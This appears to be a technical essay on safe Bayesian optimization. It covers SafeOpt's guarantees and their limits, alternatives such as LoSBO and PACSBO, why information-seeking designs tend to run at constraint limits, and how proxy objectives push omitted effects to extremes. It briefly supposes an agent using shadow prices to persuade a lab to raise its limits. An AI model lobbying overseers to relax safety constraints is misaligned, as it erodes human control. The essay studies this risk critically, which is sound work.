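Each constraint has its own predictions and lower bound, and a setting enters the safe set only if its lower bounds satisfy all q constraints. Every experiment must measure f and each gᵢ. The algorithm then picks, again from the possible maximizers and expanders, the setting with the widest interval for any of these quantities.

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, under assumptions like those of Sui and colleagues, gᵢ(xₙ) ≥ 0 holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every experiment n and every i from 1 to q. This worst-case guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the functions, provided that they stay within the complexity limit. The constraints can cover almost anything that someone can measure in each experiment, including conditions in the surroundings.

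But the theorem covers only the q quantities on the list. It doesn't bound any other quantity, even probabilistically, or provide a way to detect when one becomes unsafe.

The invented reactor shows that the safe set can include settings with much higher emissions. Suppose the only constraint is the pressure limit of 10, so that g is 10 − a − b, and measure distance as the change in a plus the change in b, so that L is 1. Suppose also, for simplicity, that measurements are exact. The designer starts from a = 1 and b = 1, where the pressure is 2 and the emission, b², is 1 unit. The margin of 8 certifies every setting within a distance of 8, including a = 0 and b = 1. An experiment there shows a margin of 9, which certifies a = 0 and b = 10. Two harmless experiments have therefore added a setting to the safe set that emits 100 units, a hundred times as much as the starting point. All the theorem's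 assumptions still hold, and the pressure at the new setting is exactly 10, which the constraint allows.

If the designer adds a limit of 25 on the emission, the safe set can no longer extend past b = 5. Exploration also slows down, because the emission can change by up to 20 units per unit of b. The first experiment, with an emission margin of 24, therefore certifies b only up to 2.2. The designer also needs a sensor in the exhaust.

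The theorem can still help with an effect that nobody listed, if the designer has established φ. In the reactor without the bypass valve, a pressure limit of 5 caps the emission at 25 units. SafeOpt keeps the pressure within that limit, and therefore the emission within its cap, throughout the run with probability at least 1 − δ. If the reactor had the valve, nothing in SafeOpt would keep it shut, since opening it doesn't change the pressure.

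Outside conditions can also affect the listed quantities. Berkenkamp and colleagues call these conditions contexts and give the weather and a robot's battery level as examples. A version of the algorithm that handles contexts has the same safety guarantee if the model includes them and if, in every context that comes up, the algorithm already has at least one setting it can certify as safe. If it has none, it can stop and ask an expert. The guarantee doesn't cover conditions left out of the model. If humidity is left out, a reactor that behaves differently in humid weather could exceed its pressure limit even though pressure is on the list.

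### Why the complexity limit is a problem

Errors about the listed quantity can also occur in a laboratory where nothing changes and the model includes every relevant condition. They come from B, the upper limit on the norm of f in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). An RKHS is the family of functions that a given kernel can build, and the norm measures how complicated a function in that family is.

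Let k(x, x′) be the similarity that the kernel assigns to two settings, on a scale where 1 means identical. A function in the family is a weighted sum of copies of the kernel, each centred on some setting cᵢ:

f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, cᵢ)  with  ‖f‖² = Σ Σ αᵢ αⱼ k(cᵢ, cⱼ)

where the double sum runs over all pairs of centres. Take two nearby settings with a similarity of 0.9. A function that equals 1 at both of them has a norm of at least 1.03. A function that equals 1 at the first and −1 at the second has a norm of at least 4.47, because the kernel treats such a sharp change over a short distance as unusual.

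Measurements can give a lower bound on the function's norm, but the theorem needs an upper bound, and measurements can't provide one because the function could be doing something more complicated between the measured points. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) reviews the known mathematical descriptions of the norm for a way to derive an upper bound. Some give only lower estimates and require exact values of the function. Others express the norm as a kind of energy that grows with rapid oscillation, which helps a mathematician's intuition but doesn't yield a number. Fiedler and colleagues know of no practical case in which someone has turned realistic engineering knowledge into an upper bound. An engineer may well know that the pressure rises by at most 0.2 bar per degree, but she is unlikely to know that the norm of the pressure function is below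 7.

Choosing a huge B to be on the safe side doesn't work either, because β grows with B. In the version of the theorem that Berkenkamp and colleagues use, the required multiplier is

β = B + 4σₙ √(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

Here σₙ is the size of the measurement noise and γ is the most information the experiments so far could have provided about the functions. With σₙ = 0.1, γ = 5 and δ = 0.01, β is 2.3 when B = 1 and 11.3 when B = 10. Bounds 11 standard deviations from the prediction may certify nothing as safe beyond the starting point. People have little feel for the scale of B, so nobody can say in advance what a moderately cautious value would be.

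The original formula, from Sui and colleagues, gives an even larger multiplier. It is √(2B² + 300γ ln³(t/δ)), which comes to about 700 in the tenth experiment with B = 1 and the same γ and δ. People who wanted a working algorithm understandably replaced the formula with a small constant. Berkenkamp and colleagues set β to 2 in their experiments and explain that a constant roughly limits the chance of failure in each round instead of over the whole run. Other groups have used 3 or 4. According to Fiedler and colleagues, every implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that they knew of used a rule of thumb of this kind, and the theorem does not cover any of these rules.

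Safe sets based on Gaussian processes remain common, as Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, point out.

### How often the rule of thumb fails

Fiedler and colleagues tested the consequences on artificial functions, whose norms they could set exactly. They first generated 100 functions with a norm of 10 and 10,000 noisy data sets for each, and checked whether the band μ ± 2σ contained the whole function. On average, it failed for 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation was 3,882, larger than the average, so the band must have failed far more often for some functions than for others.

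A function can leave its confidence band without causing an accident, because the algorithm may never try settings near where that happens. Fiedler and colleagues therefore ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on one test function. They fixed β at 2 and gave the algorithm correct or slightly cautious values for everything else. It tried at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 runs.

That function was an especially bad case. A broader comparison ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on each of 100 functions. With β = 2, the worst function had the same violation rate, 28.62 percent, but the average over all the functions was 3.95 percent.

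| Version of the algorithm | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Norm limit of 2.5, too low | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Norm limit of 10, correct | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Norm limit of 20, too high | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
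| Lipschitz-only | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

Final performance measures how far the algorithm progressed from the safety threshold towards the function's highest value. The three versions with a norm limit use a modern formula to calculate β from the settings tried so far and a value of B that someone must supply.

With the correct norm limit B, none of the million runs violated the constraint, consistent with the theorem. But nearly a third of those runs never started, and with a B only twice as large as necessary, more than two thirds did not. Perhaps the most worrying result came from setting B too low, when the algorithm violated the constraint in 1,338 of 10,000 runs on the worst function. The average violation rate across functions was 0.859 percent, below the 1 percent that δ was supposed to allow, so a designer who looked only at the average would think the algorithm was working.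 But the theorem's limit applies to each function separately, and a laboratory with one reactor faces only one function, whose violation rate may be far above the average.

Using the wrong kernel can also cause violations. In another test, Fiedler and colleagues set the kernel's length scale, the distance over which results are assumed to stay similar, to four times its true value. They report violations in 12.57 percent of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs on the worst function. These figures can't both be right, because the worst function's rate, 9.43 percent, can't be lower than the average, but either would be far above the permitted 1 percent. When they used the wrong type of kernel with the right length scale, they noticed almost no difference in the algorithm's performance.

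The functions were artificial and their norm of 10 was a choice, so these percentages don't estimate how often real laboratories have accidents. The formula above makes β at least as large as B, so a fixed β of 2 is well below what the theorem requires for such functions, though it might do better on simpler ones. Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that people have used constant multipliers successfully on real equipment, and Berkenkamp and colleagues had no violations in 30 trials of a small drone's controller with β at 2. But Fiedler and colleagues object that SafeOpt is meant for situations in which even one violation is unacceptable. Users in those situations can't find a large enough β by trial and error, because the errors would be the accidents that the algorithm is supposed to prevent.

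### Relying on the slope instead

Fiedler and colleagues propose to drop the norm from the safety check. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization or LoSBO, needs the Lipschitz constant L and a number E that the measurement error never exceeds. If an experiment at x gives a reading of y, the true value there is at least y − E. LoSBO therefore certifies a new setting x′ when

y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

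In the worked case, a reading of 1.1 at x = 0 with an error of at most 0.1 gives a lower bound of 1, and with L = 2 this again certifies settings up to 0.5. The Gaussian process still helps decide which safe setting to try next, but it does not affect which settings count as safe. A badly chosen kernel or β can now waste experiments but cannot make them unsafe. The guarantee also has no failure probability δ, so LoSBO never violates the constraint if L and E are correct.

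The advantage of L and E is that engineers have some idea of their values. L is the steepest slope that the quantity can have. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, and say that practitioners have to judge case by case whether the assumptions hold.

If L is too small, a single step can take the algorithm from a comfortable margin to a violation. In the worked case, if the true slope can reach 3 instead of 2, the value at x = 0.5 could be as low as −0.5. Estimating L from experiments doesn't solve this where every violation counts, because those experiments would already have to be safe. To obtain L, Fiedler and colleagues evaluated each test function on a fine grid, found its steepest slope and added 10 percent, which nobody can do with a real reactor.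 The zeros in the last row of the table therefore confirm the proof when its assumptions hold, but they aren't evidence that a designer can find a valid L in practice.

The limit on measurement error, E, can also cause problems. Many statistical models assume Gaussian noise, which has no maximum, so no finite E can cover every possible error. *Towards safe Bayesian optimization with Wiener kernel regression* (2025) offers a new error bound for that case, but the bound is probabilistic and so lacks the certainty of LoSBO. Even when E is correct, a safe setting near the threshold can produce a reading below it, and an operator who sees this may shut down the plant unnecessarily. Fiedler and colleagues used twice the true error limit in their tests for this reason.

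LoSBO also lacks a proof that it will find a good setting. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that there are functions on which it fails to explore properly, though they didn't come across one. This is a minor drawback for someone who wants to limit what an experimenting system does. A more serious drawback is that LoSBO, like SafeOpt, has to go through a list of settings. With 50 values for each of six controls, the list has more than 15 billion entries. Fiedler and colleagues avoid this with a variant that searches directly within the safe set, which is a collection of balls around the settings already tried. The safety guarantee carries over, since it depends only on staying inside the balls.

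### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, object that L and E are usually unknown too, and that estimating a Lipschitz constant is itself tricky. They instead keep the norm and estimate it during the run.

The obvious estimate is the norm of the Gaussian process's prediction μ, which can be computed. It approaches the true norm from below as the experiments cover more of the range, and an estimate that is too low leads to violations. Tokmak and colleagues therefore correct it with a small neural network. They run SafeOpt on many artificial functions with known norms, record how the estimate develops as the data accumulate, and train the network to predict the true norm from that record.

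Then they check the network's answer. Given the real measurements so far, they generate q random functions that fit them and calculate the norm of each. The estimate B passes if

B ≥ (average norm of the random functions) + w  with  w = √( ln(2/δ) · R² / 2q )

where R is the difference between the largest and smallest norms that the random functions can have. If B fails, the algorithm generates more random functions, up to a maximum, and then raises B by a safety factor. Suppose that 1,000 random functions have an average norm of 6, that their norms can range from 2 to 12, and that δ is 0.01. Then w is about 0.5, so B must be at least 6.5.

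Tokmak and colleagues prove that a B that passes this test is at least as large as the true norm with probability 1 − δ. The user no longer has to guess B, but the proof assumes that the true function's norm is no higher than the average norm of infinitely many such random functions. Generating more functions makes the average more precise and w smaller, but it can't show that the assumption is true. If a reactor's pressure jumps suddenly at one untested temperature, its true function might be much more complicated than the average random function through the same points, and the estimate would then be too low.

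PACSBO also estimates separate norms for the area around past experiments and for the full range of settings. Physical systems often behave smoothly in normal operation and erratically when something goes wrong. A single norm for the full range would have to allow for the erratic behaviour, which would make the algorithm too cautious even where it has plenty of data. A smaller norm for the well-explored area means it can move faster there.

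### Calibrating on past errors

Conformal prediction needs no assumption about the shape of f. It sets the safety margin from the errors in earlier predictions. Suppose a laboratory has compared 99 predicted pressures with the measured ones and sorted the errors by size. If the next error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, it has at least a 95 percent chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest of those 99. The laboratory can use that error as its margin even if the Gaussian process predicts poorly, though the margin will then be wide.

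This argument requires the new case to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that any order of the 100 cases would have been equally likely. An algorithm that chooses its own experiments breaks this requirement, because it keeps trying conditions that its earlier experiments didn't cover. If the chemist has checked her pressure model only between 60 and 80 °C, she can infer little from its errors there about its errors at 100 °C.

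Online versions of the method drop exchangeability and adjust the margin as they go. Let m be the current margin, α the tolerated share of violations and η a step size. After each experiment, the algorithm raises m by η(1 − α) if there was a violation and lowers it by ηα if there wasn't. With α at 5 percent, one violation raises the margin by as much as 19 clean experiments lower it. If V is the number of violations in T experiments, the changes add up to

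(final m) − (initial m) = η(V − αT)

If the margin stays bounded, the share of violations, V/T, cannot exceed α in the long run. The designer can keep the margin bounded by having the algorithm return to a setting she knows to be safe whenever the margin becomes large enough. The method therefore needs a reliable fallback and prompt, accurate reports of every violation, but it doesn't require a known norm or slope.

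In return, it limits how often violations happen. With a limit of 5 percent, 1,000 experiments can include about 50 violations. A long run without violations also lowers the safety margin, so the algorithm chooses riskier experiments until one violates the constraint. If α is zero, the margin never falls, but it still rises only after a violation. This may be acceptable for film recommendations, where the worst outcome is that someone dislikes a film. It is much less acceptable for a reactor that can burst, since the first violation may destroy it.

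Limiting how often the pressure exceeds its limit is also weak protection for anything outside the laboratory. If φ caps the emission at 25 units whenever the pressure stays within its limit, this method keeps the emission within that cap in about 95 percent of experiments. In the other 5 percent, it doesn't limit how far the pressure can overshoot or how much is then released through the exhaust.

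## Why the search for information often ends at the limit

In the invented reactor, SafeOpt could certify the setting a = 0 and b = 10, where the pressure is exactly at its limit, after two harmless experiments. But a system that seeks information will run the reactor there only if that setting has the highest score. The second premise of the argument is that the score tends to be highest at the limit.

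### Learning a slope

Suppose a response rises in a straight line from a known starting point, so each reading is y = θx plus noise, and the experimenter wants to learn the slope θ. Her prior for θ is a normal distribution with variance τ². The noise has variance σ², and she takes n readings, each at x = r or x = −r. Her uncertainty afterwards follows from Bayes' rule:

1 / (variance after) = 1/τ² + n r²/σ²

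The entropy of a normal distribution is half the logarithm of its variance, plus a constant. The expected information gain is therefore half the logarithm of the variance before divided by the variance after:

EIG = ½ ln(1 + n r² τ²/σ²)

The natural logarithm gives the answer in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. With four readings and τ = σ = 1, the gain is 0.80 nats at r = 1 and 1.42 nats at r = 2. The gain keeps rising with r, so if a constraint keeps x between −c and c, the most informative readings are at −c and c.

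The search often ends at the limit because slopes are easier to tell apart at greater distances. Two slopes that differ by 0.5 predict readings 0.5 apart at x = 1 and 1 apart at x = 2, while the noise stays the same. Because n and r² appear in the formula only as a product, doubling the distance gives as much information as quadrupling the number of readings. At r = 1, the experimenter would need 16 readings to learn as much as she would from four at r = 2. When each reading takes a day or requires another patient, she has a strong reason to go to the limit.

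The result depends on the noise being equally large everywhere. If its standard deviation grew in proportion to the distance from zero, readings at all distances would be equally informative. If it grew faster, readings closer to zero would be more informative.

### What a limit costs

A constraint is active when the chosen experiment reaches its limit exactly, so that relaxing the limit would change the choice. In the slope problem, the value of relaxing a limit c slightly is the rate at which the gain rises with c:

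dEIG/dc = n c τ² / (σ² + n c² τ²)

With the same numbers as before, this rate is 0.80 nats per unit at c = 1 and 0.47 at c = 2. Economists call it a shadow price, and mathematicians call it a Lagrange multiplier. It is zero for a constraint that isn't active. In the slope problem it is positive at every limit, so raising the limit always brings more information. If an agent could persuade the laboratory to raise a limit, it could use the shadow price to estimate how much information a small increase would bring.

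The designer can also use the shadow prices to see which of her constraints are shaping the experiments. But this check can't reveal an effect she omitted, because that effect has no constraint and therefore no shadow price.

If the agent has only a short list of settings, a limit can also affect its choice without being reached. The chemist's limit of 8 bar ruled out the test at 100 °C, and she chose one that reached only 6 bar because her list had nothing in between. If she could choose any temperature, and pressure rose evenly between 80 and 100 °C, she would run the test at about 93 °C, where the pressure would reach the 8 bar limit.

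### Several unknowns at once

Most experiments have more than one unknown. Suppose the reactor's yield is θₐa + θ_b b plus noise, and the agent has to learn both coefficients. If X is the table of settings, with one row per run, the matrix XᵀX summarizes how much the agent can learn about the coefficients from the runs. A D-optimal design is a choice of settings that maximizes the determinant of this matrix, which minimizes the size of the region of plausible coefficients. In the slope problem, the matrix is the single number n r².

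Expected information gain leads to almost the same choice. For a linear model with normal noise, it is

EIG = ½ ln det(I + Σ XᵀX/σ²)

where Σ describes the prior uncertainty about the coefficients and I is the identity matrix. As the number of runs grows, the prior matters less, and the design with the highest gain approaches the D-optimal one. The textbook chapter *Model-based Design for GPs* puts the best inputs for learning regression coefficients at the corners of the experimental region, "for better or worse".

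For the reactor, whose pressure limit is a + b ≤ 10, the D-optimal design has half the runs at a = 10, b = 0 and half at a = 0, b = 10. One run at each point gives a determinant of 10,000, compared with 625 for one run each at (5, 0) and (0, 5). Every run is at the pressure limit, and half of them emit 100 units, the most the exhaust can release, although the calculation did not include emissions.

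If the agent also has to learn a baseline yield, the best design moves a third of the runs to a = 0 and b = 0, where the pressure is zero, and keeps the other two thirds at the limit. A more flexible model also moves some runs inward. When the response depends on a single setting, the D-optimal design for a straight line with an unknown intercept puts half the runs at each end of the range. For a quadratic curve it puts a third at each end and a third in the middle, and for a cubic it puts a quarter at each end and the rest inside. The share at the ends falls as the curve becomes more flexible but never reaches zero.

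### Precise answers from the wrong model

All these designs assume that the model is right. MacKay (1992), in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, derived three criteria for choosing measurements, each based on a different definition of what the experimenter wants to learn. He warned that all three assume the truth is among the models under consideration, and that this assumption might be their main weakness.

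The slope problem shows how that can go wrong. Suppose the true response is x − 0.2x³, which is nearly straight close to zero and then bends. Readings at x = 1 and x = −1 give an estimated slope of 0.8 on average, while readings at 2 and −2 give 0.2. After four readings, the experimenter's standard deviation for the slope is 0.45 in the first case and 0.24 in the second. Going further out has made her more confident in a less accurate estimate of the slope near zero. A reading at 1 could expose the mistake, but that possibility doesn't raise the reading's score.

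If she doubts that the line is straight, she has to build that doubt into the model or the score herself, for example by including a curved term.

### The edge of the search region

A common way of choosing experiments with a Gaussian process also favours the edge, even though a Gaussian process makes weaker assumptions about the shape of the response. *Adaptive Local Kernels Formulation of Mutual Information* (2021), which deals with choosing buildings to inspect after an earthquake, describes a rule called Active Learning MacKay. The rule picks the inputs about which the model is most uncertain. With a Gaussian process, those inputs lie on the boundary of the input region, where much of the information from each observation is wasted on improving predictions outside the region, where none are needed.

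Seeking uncertainty is the same as seeking information if the experimenter looks one reading ahead. For a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, the expected gain from one reading is

EIG(x) = ½ ln(1 + s²(x)/σₙ²)

where s²(x) is the model's current variance at x and σₙ² is the variance of the noise. This is the slope formula again for a single reading, because r²τ² is the prior variance of θx at x = r. In both cases, the best reading is at the setting where the model is least certain of the true value.

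Bånkestad, Jarl and Sjölund (2026), in *Boundary Variance Inflation Causes Acquisition Bias in Gaussian Processes*, explain that this setting is so often at the edge of the region because a setting there can have past experiments only on the inside, while one in the middle can have them on every side.

Suppose adjacent settings on a line have a similarity of 0.5, settings further apart have none, and every variance starts at 1. An exact reading at one neighbour reduces a setting's variance by 0.5², or 0.25. A middle setting with readings on both sides then has a variance of 0.5, while an end setting with a reading on its one side has a variance of 0.75, so the rule would try the end next. The imbalance grows with the number of controls, because the share of the space around a corner that lies inside the region falls from a quarter with two controls to 1/64 with six.

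If the kernel is fixed, the variance depends only on which settings the experimenter has tried, not on the results, so the rule can keep choosing corners even if nothing interesting happens there. Bånkestad and colleagues generated 10,000 random sets of 15 past experiments with two controls and recorded which setting each rule would choose next. Choosing the highest variance, which is equivalent to choosing the highest one-step information gain, concentrated the choices at the corners. They then generated 1,000 random sets of 50 past experiments for each of two, three, four and six controls. This rule still favoured the boundary after they corrected for the larger share of the space that lies near it when there are more controls. The results matched when the rules chose a series of experiments on standard test functions.

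These tests kept the kernel fixed. In practice an algorithm usually adjusts the kernel as results come in, and Bånkestad and colleagues acknowledge that this can strengthen or weaken the bias. They also tried to remove the bias with a kernel that treats the boundary as a mirror, so that edge settings have reflected neighbours on the far side. Reflected data can't replace real readings from beyond the boundary, and this kernel removed only 7 percent of the excess concentration with two controls and 28 percent with six.

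The same tendency appears when the goal is to find the best setting. Siivola, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Correcting Boundary Over-Exploration Deficiencies in Bayesian Optimization with Virtual Derivative Sign Observations*, observed that most selection rules place too many experiments at the boundary. This is wasteful if the designer has deliberately made the search region so large that the best setting is unlikely to be on its boundary.

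Their solution is to change the model's predictions near the boundary. When the algorithm proposes a setting within 1 percent of the region's width from the edge, it adds an invented observation that results get worse towards the edge at that point, instead of running the experiment, and then chooses again. On 100 random functions of three variables and 14 benchmark functions, this did at least as well as the standard method, and its results varied less from run to run.

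This shows that a changed prior can reduce the preference for the edge. But it works only if the designer knows that the best setting is inside the limits, and it is less suited to an agent that seeks information for its own sake. Siivola and colleagues note that observing the direction of a slope reduces the local variance less than a real reading does, so a rule that follows the variance would still favor the edge. They also mention that planning several experiments ahead could reduce the problem but would take a lot of computation.

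### Asking for predictions

A more general remedy is for the agent to choose the experiment that most improves its predictions across the whole region, rather than the one whose result it is least able to predict. One such criterion, integrated mean-squared prediction error, averages the model's variance over all the settings. *Model-based Design for GPs* compares a 25-point design chosen by this criterion with one chosen to maximize entropy. The entropy design puts many points at the boundary, while the prediction design avoids it. A point on the edge of a square is close to only about half as many other settings as one well inside, so it does less to reduce the average variance.

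Bånkestad and colleagues tested two prediction-oriented criteria. The first measures the total variance a reading would remove, and the second averages how much a reading would reveal about the result at each of many target settings. With two controls, most of the settings chosen under the first criterion lay in a square frame just inside the boundary, and most of those chosen under the second lay in a smaller frame further in. Under both criteria, the choices still depend on the geometry of the region instead of the results, but they are no longer at the corners.

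This remedy works because, in a Gaussian process, a reading gives information mainly about nearby points. It would change nothing in the slope problem, where the error in the prediction at any x is x times the error in the slope. The reading that tells the agent most about the slope therefore also improves its predictions most, and that reading is still at the limit. So how far a designer can move experiments inward by asking for predictions depends on the model.

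### The edge of the safe set

The findings about boundary uncertainty concern the edge of the search region (the range of settings that the equipment or the designer allows), not the edge of the safe set. The reactor's search region is a square, because a and b can each be anything from 0 to 10, and the pressure limit cuts it diagonally. The corner at a = 0 and b = 0 is as far from the pressure limit as the reactor can be, while the middle of the square, at a = 5 and b = 5, is exactly at the limit. A preference for corners may therefore lead an agent to a closed valve just as easily as to a dangerous pressure.

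The edge of the search region matters most for controls that no constraint restricts, such as the reactor's bypass valve. If the yield might also depend linearly on the valve's setting d, and d can go up to 10, the D-optimal design for the three coefficients opens the valve fully in five of every nine runs.

Where the two edges are close together, extra uncertainty can also prevent an experiment. Bånkestad and colleagues point out that it can make settings near the boundary harder to certify as safe. The safety check can then exclude an experiment there that might have taught the agent more.

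SafeOpt's expanders draw experiments towards the edge of the safe set for a different reason, to certify the settings beyond it. Bottero and colleagues pursue the same aim by calculating information directly. Their exploration score for a safe setting x asks how much a reading at x would reveal about whether some other setting z is safe:

score(x) = max over z of { H[is z safe?] − E( H[is z safe?] after a reading at x ) }

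The entropy H is only 0.14 bits if z has a 2 percent chance of being unsafe, and it rises to one bit at 50 percent. The settings whose safety is most uncertain therefore lie outside the safe set, and a reading taken closer to them reveals more about them. As a result, searching for x and z together usually leads to an x at the edge of the safe set.

A second score measures how much a reading would reveal about the highest value the agent can safely reach. The algorithm computes this score and the exploration score for every safe setting, then runs the experiment with the highest score of either kind. In a one-dimensional example where the same function was both the objective and the constraint, both scores initially peaked at the edge of the safe set. After more readings there, the exploration score was still highest at the edge, but the second score had almost vanished there and peaked inside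 the set, because the best setting was no longer likely to be near the edge.

Bottero and colleagues expect each score to work badly alone. An agent using only the exploration score would keep sampling near the edge of the safe set until the set stopped growing, and would then make the uncertainty there very low before sampling the inside. An agent using only the other score could get stuck in a safe set that is too small, the problem that led Sui and colleagues to add expanders. In an example run of the combined method, the agent alternated between expanding the safe set and narrowing down the best value.

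How strongly an agent is drawn to the edge depends on what it still has to learn. Both scores are bounded by quantities that shrink with the model's variance, so neither can stay high where the model is already nearly certain. An agent looking for the best yield may experiment at the edge for a while and then settle inside it, but an agent that has to find out exactly how far it can safely go will run most of its experiments at the edge.

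The two-standard-deviation check keeps early experiments well below the limit, but much of that margin disappears as the agent learns. If the pressure limit is 10, the safe set ends at a predicted pressure of 8 while the standard deviation is 1, and at 9.8 once readings have reduced the standard deviation to 0.1.

### When the best experiment lies inside

In some problems the most informative experiment is far from any limit. Suppose a substance decays, and the fraction left after x hours is y = exp(−θx), where θ is the unknown decay rate. Whatever the rate, all of the substance is left at x = 0 and nearly none is left after a very long time, so a reading is useful for estimating θ only in between.

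To find the best time, take the derivative of y with respect to θ, which says how strongly the reading responds to a small change in the rate. Its size is x exp(−θx), and it is largest at x = 1/θ. For a best guess of 0.5 per hour, the best time is two hours. If the prior for θ and the noise both have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the curve is close to straight over the plausible range of θ, the gains are approximately:

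| Time of reading | Fraction left at the best guess | Approximate information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.61 | 0.16 nats |
| 2 hours | 0.37 | 0.22 nats |
| 4 hours | 0.14 | 0.13 nats |
| 10 hours | 0.01 | 0.002 nats |

A limit of 10 hours would not be active here. Raising it to 20 would not change the agent's choice, so the limit's shadow price is zero. A limit of one hour would be active because the best time for the reading is later, and the agent would take it at exactly one hour.

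The same thing happens with drug doses. Suppose the chance that a patient reacts to a drug rises with the dose along an S-shaped curve, and the experimenter knows how steep the curve is but not where it lies. The information from one patient is then proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a reaction. This product is largest, at 0.25, for the dose at which half the patients react, and it falls to 0.09 for a dose at which 90 percent do. But if an ethics committee allows only doses at which at most 10 percent of patients react, the most informative permitted dose is the one at the limit.

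When the gain rises to a single peak, the limit is active exactly when it comes before the peak. The slope problem is the extreme case because its gain has no peak. Whether the second premise holds therefore depends on the particular experiment, and a designer can often check it before the first run by calculating the gain on both sides of each limit.

She can also create a peak by subtracting a penalty that grows with distance. In the slope problem with four readings, subtracting 0.2r² from the gain puts the best r at 1.5, so a limit of 2 no longer affects the choice. King's proposal to include safety and environmental risk in the score would have this kind of effect, though choosing the size of the penalty takes judgement.

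### Keeping a margin

A designer could respond to the second premise by setting the limit lower than necessary. If the reactor can tolerate a pressure of 10, the designer sets the limit at 8. Engineers do this routinely, and it protects well against errors in the constrained quantity itself. A margin of one percentage point, for example, would have covered the small violation in the simulated water tanks.

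Adding a margin to a limit does not change the tendency to go to the limit. Bottero and colleagues note that any known threshold can become part of the constraint function, so an algorithm treats a limit with a margin like any other limit. With the pressure limit at 8, the D-optimal design for the two coefficients moves to (8, 0) and (0, 8), and the agent works at the new limit in every run.

The tighter limit also reduces the information gained. In the slope problem, lowering the limit from 2 to 1.6 reduces the gain from four readings from 1.42 to 1.21 nats, and the experimenter needs seven readings instead of four to make up the loss. The shadow price rises from 0.47 to 0.57 nats per unit, so relaxing the limit slightly now adds more information than before. If people who are impatient for results can also change the limit, the designer should expect them to ask to relax it.

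A margin helps with an omitted effect only if the effect is tied to the constrained quantity. A pressure limit of 8 caps the reactor's exhaust emission at 64 units, but it doesn't limit what escapes through the bypass valve. Keeping the valve setting d at 2 or below would cap that venting at 100 units instead of 500. To get the same protection against effects she hasn't thought of, the designer would have to narrow the range of every control, including those she has no reason to suspect.

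## Effects the designer left out of the model

The third premise of the argument is that effects omitted from the model can be large at the limit. The argument needs this premise because running an experiment at the limit isn't harmful in itself. In the invented reactor, whether the premise holds depends on what the system is trying to learn.

### One pressure limit, two emissions

Suppose the information from a run grows as a + 2b, so that a unit of b adds twice as much as a unit of a. The pressure limit is still a + b ≤ 10. Replacing a unit of a with a unit of b leaves the pressure unchanged and adds one unit of information, so the best allowed setting is a = 0 and b = 10. The emission, b², is then 100, the most the exhaust can release.

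If the information instead grows as 2a + b, the same reasoning gives a = 10 and b = 0, where the emission is zero. The reactor, the constraint and the selection rule are the same as before, and the only change is which control yields more information.

The emission is 100 if a unit of b is worth 1 percent more than a unit of a, and zero if it is worth 1 percent less. If the two are worth exactly the same, every setting along the pressure limit has the same score, so the emission depends on how the software breaks ties.

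A fair comparison is with an experimenter who picks allowed settings at random, whose emission would average 16.7. If the designer knows only that one control is more informative than the other, and each is equally likely to be that one, a system that seeks information will emit 50 on average, three times the random average. But this result depends on how the omitted effect varies with the settings. If the reactor emitted a × b instead of b², the emission would be highest in the middle of the pressure limit and zero at both ends, so a system that seeks information would emit nothing.

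| Omitted effect | Average at random allowed settings | Information grows as a + 2b | Information grows as 2a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| b² | 16.7 | 100 | 0 |
| a × b | 8.3 | 0 | 0 |

The harm depends on how the omitted effect is linked to the information the agent seeks, and the designer can't check that link for an effect she hasn't thought of.

The rule also leads to trade-offs that the designer would probably reject if she saw them. If information grows as a + 2b, setting a = 5 and b = 5 yields 15 units of information and emits 25. Moving to a = 0 and b = 10 yields a third more information but quadruples the emission.

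The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the general pattern in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a comment on the website Edge.org. He wrote that a system optimizing a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that the result may be highly undesirable if people care about one of those variables. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

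The word "often" matters, because if opening the reactor's bypass valve has no effect on the information, the rule favours neither opening it nor keeping it shut. The valve goes to an extreme only when that raises the value of the objective, for instance because venting makes the readings clearer. An extreme can also be harmless. An emission of zero is as extreme as an emission of 100, so Russell's remark applies to both versions of the reactor, though only one of them is a problem for the neighbours.

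### When an incomplete objective does harm

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) uses a model to prove when leaving something out leads to harm. In the model, the state of the world s is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that a person cares about. Her utility U(s) rises with each attribute. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, and the cost C also rises with each attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value.

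The person can't describe everything she cares about, so she gives a robot a proxy, a simplified objective that depends on only J of the L attributes. The robot changes the world gradually, staying within the resource limit, and raises the proxy as high as possible. She knows nothing else about how it will behave.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. Suppose all four start at 5. Their squares then add up to 100, and utility is 20, the highest possible. The designer includes only revenue and engagement in the proxy that the system maximizes. If each attribute can fall as low as zero,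 the system raises those two to 7.07 each and reduces the other two to zero. The proxy rises from 10 to 14.1, while utility falls from 20 to 14.1. Utility would end at 17.3 if the proxy included three attributes, and at 10 if it included only one.

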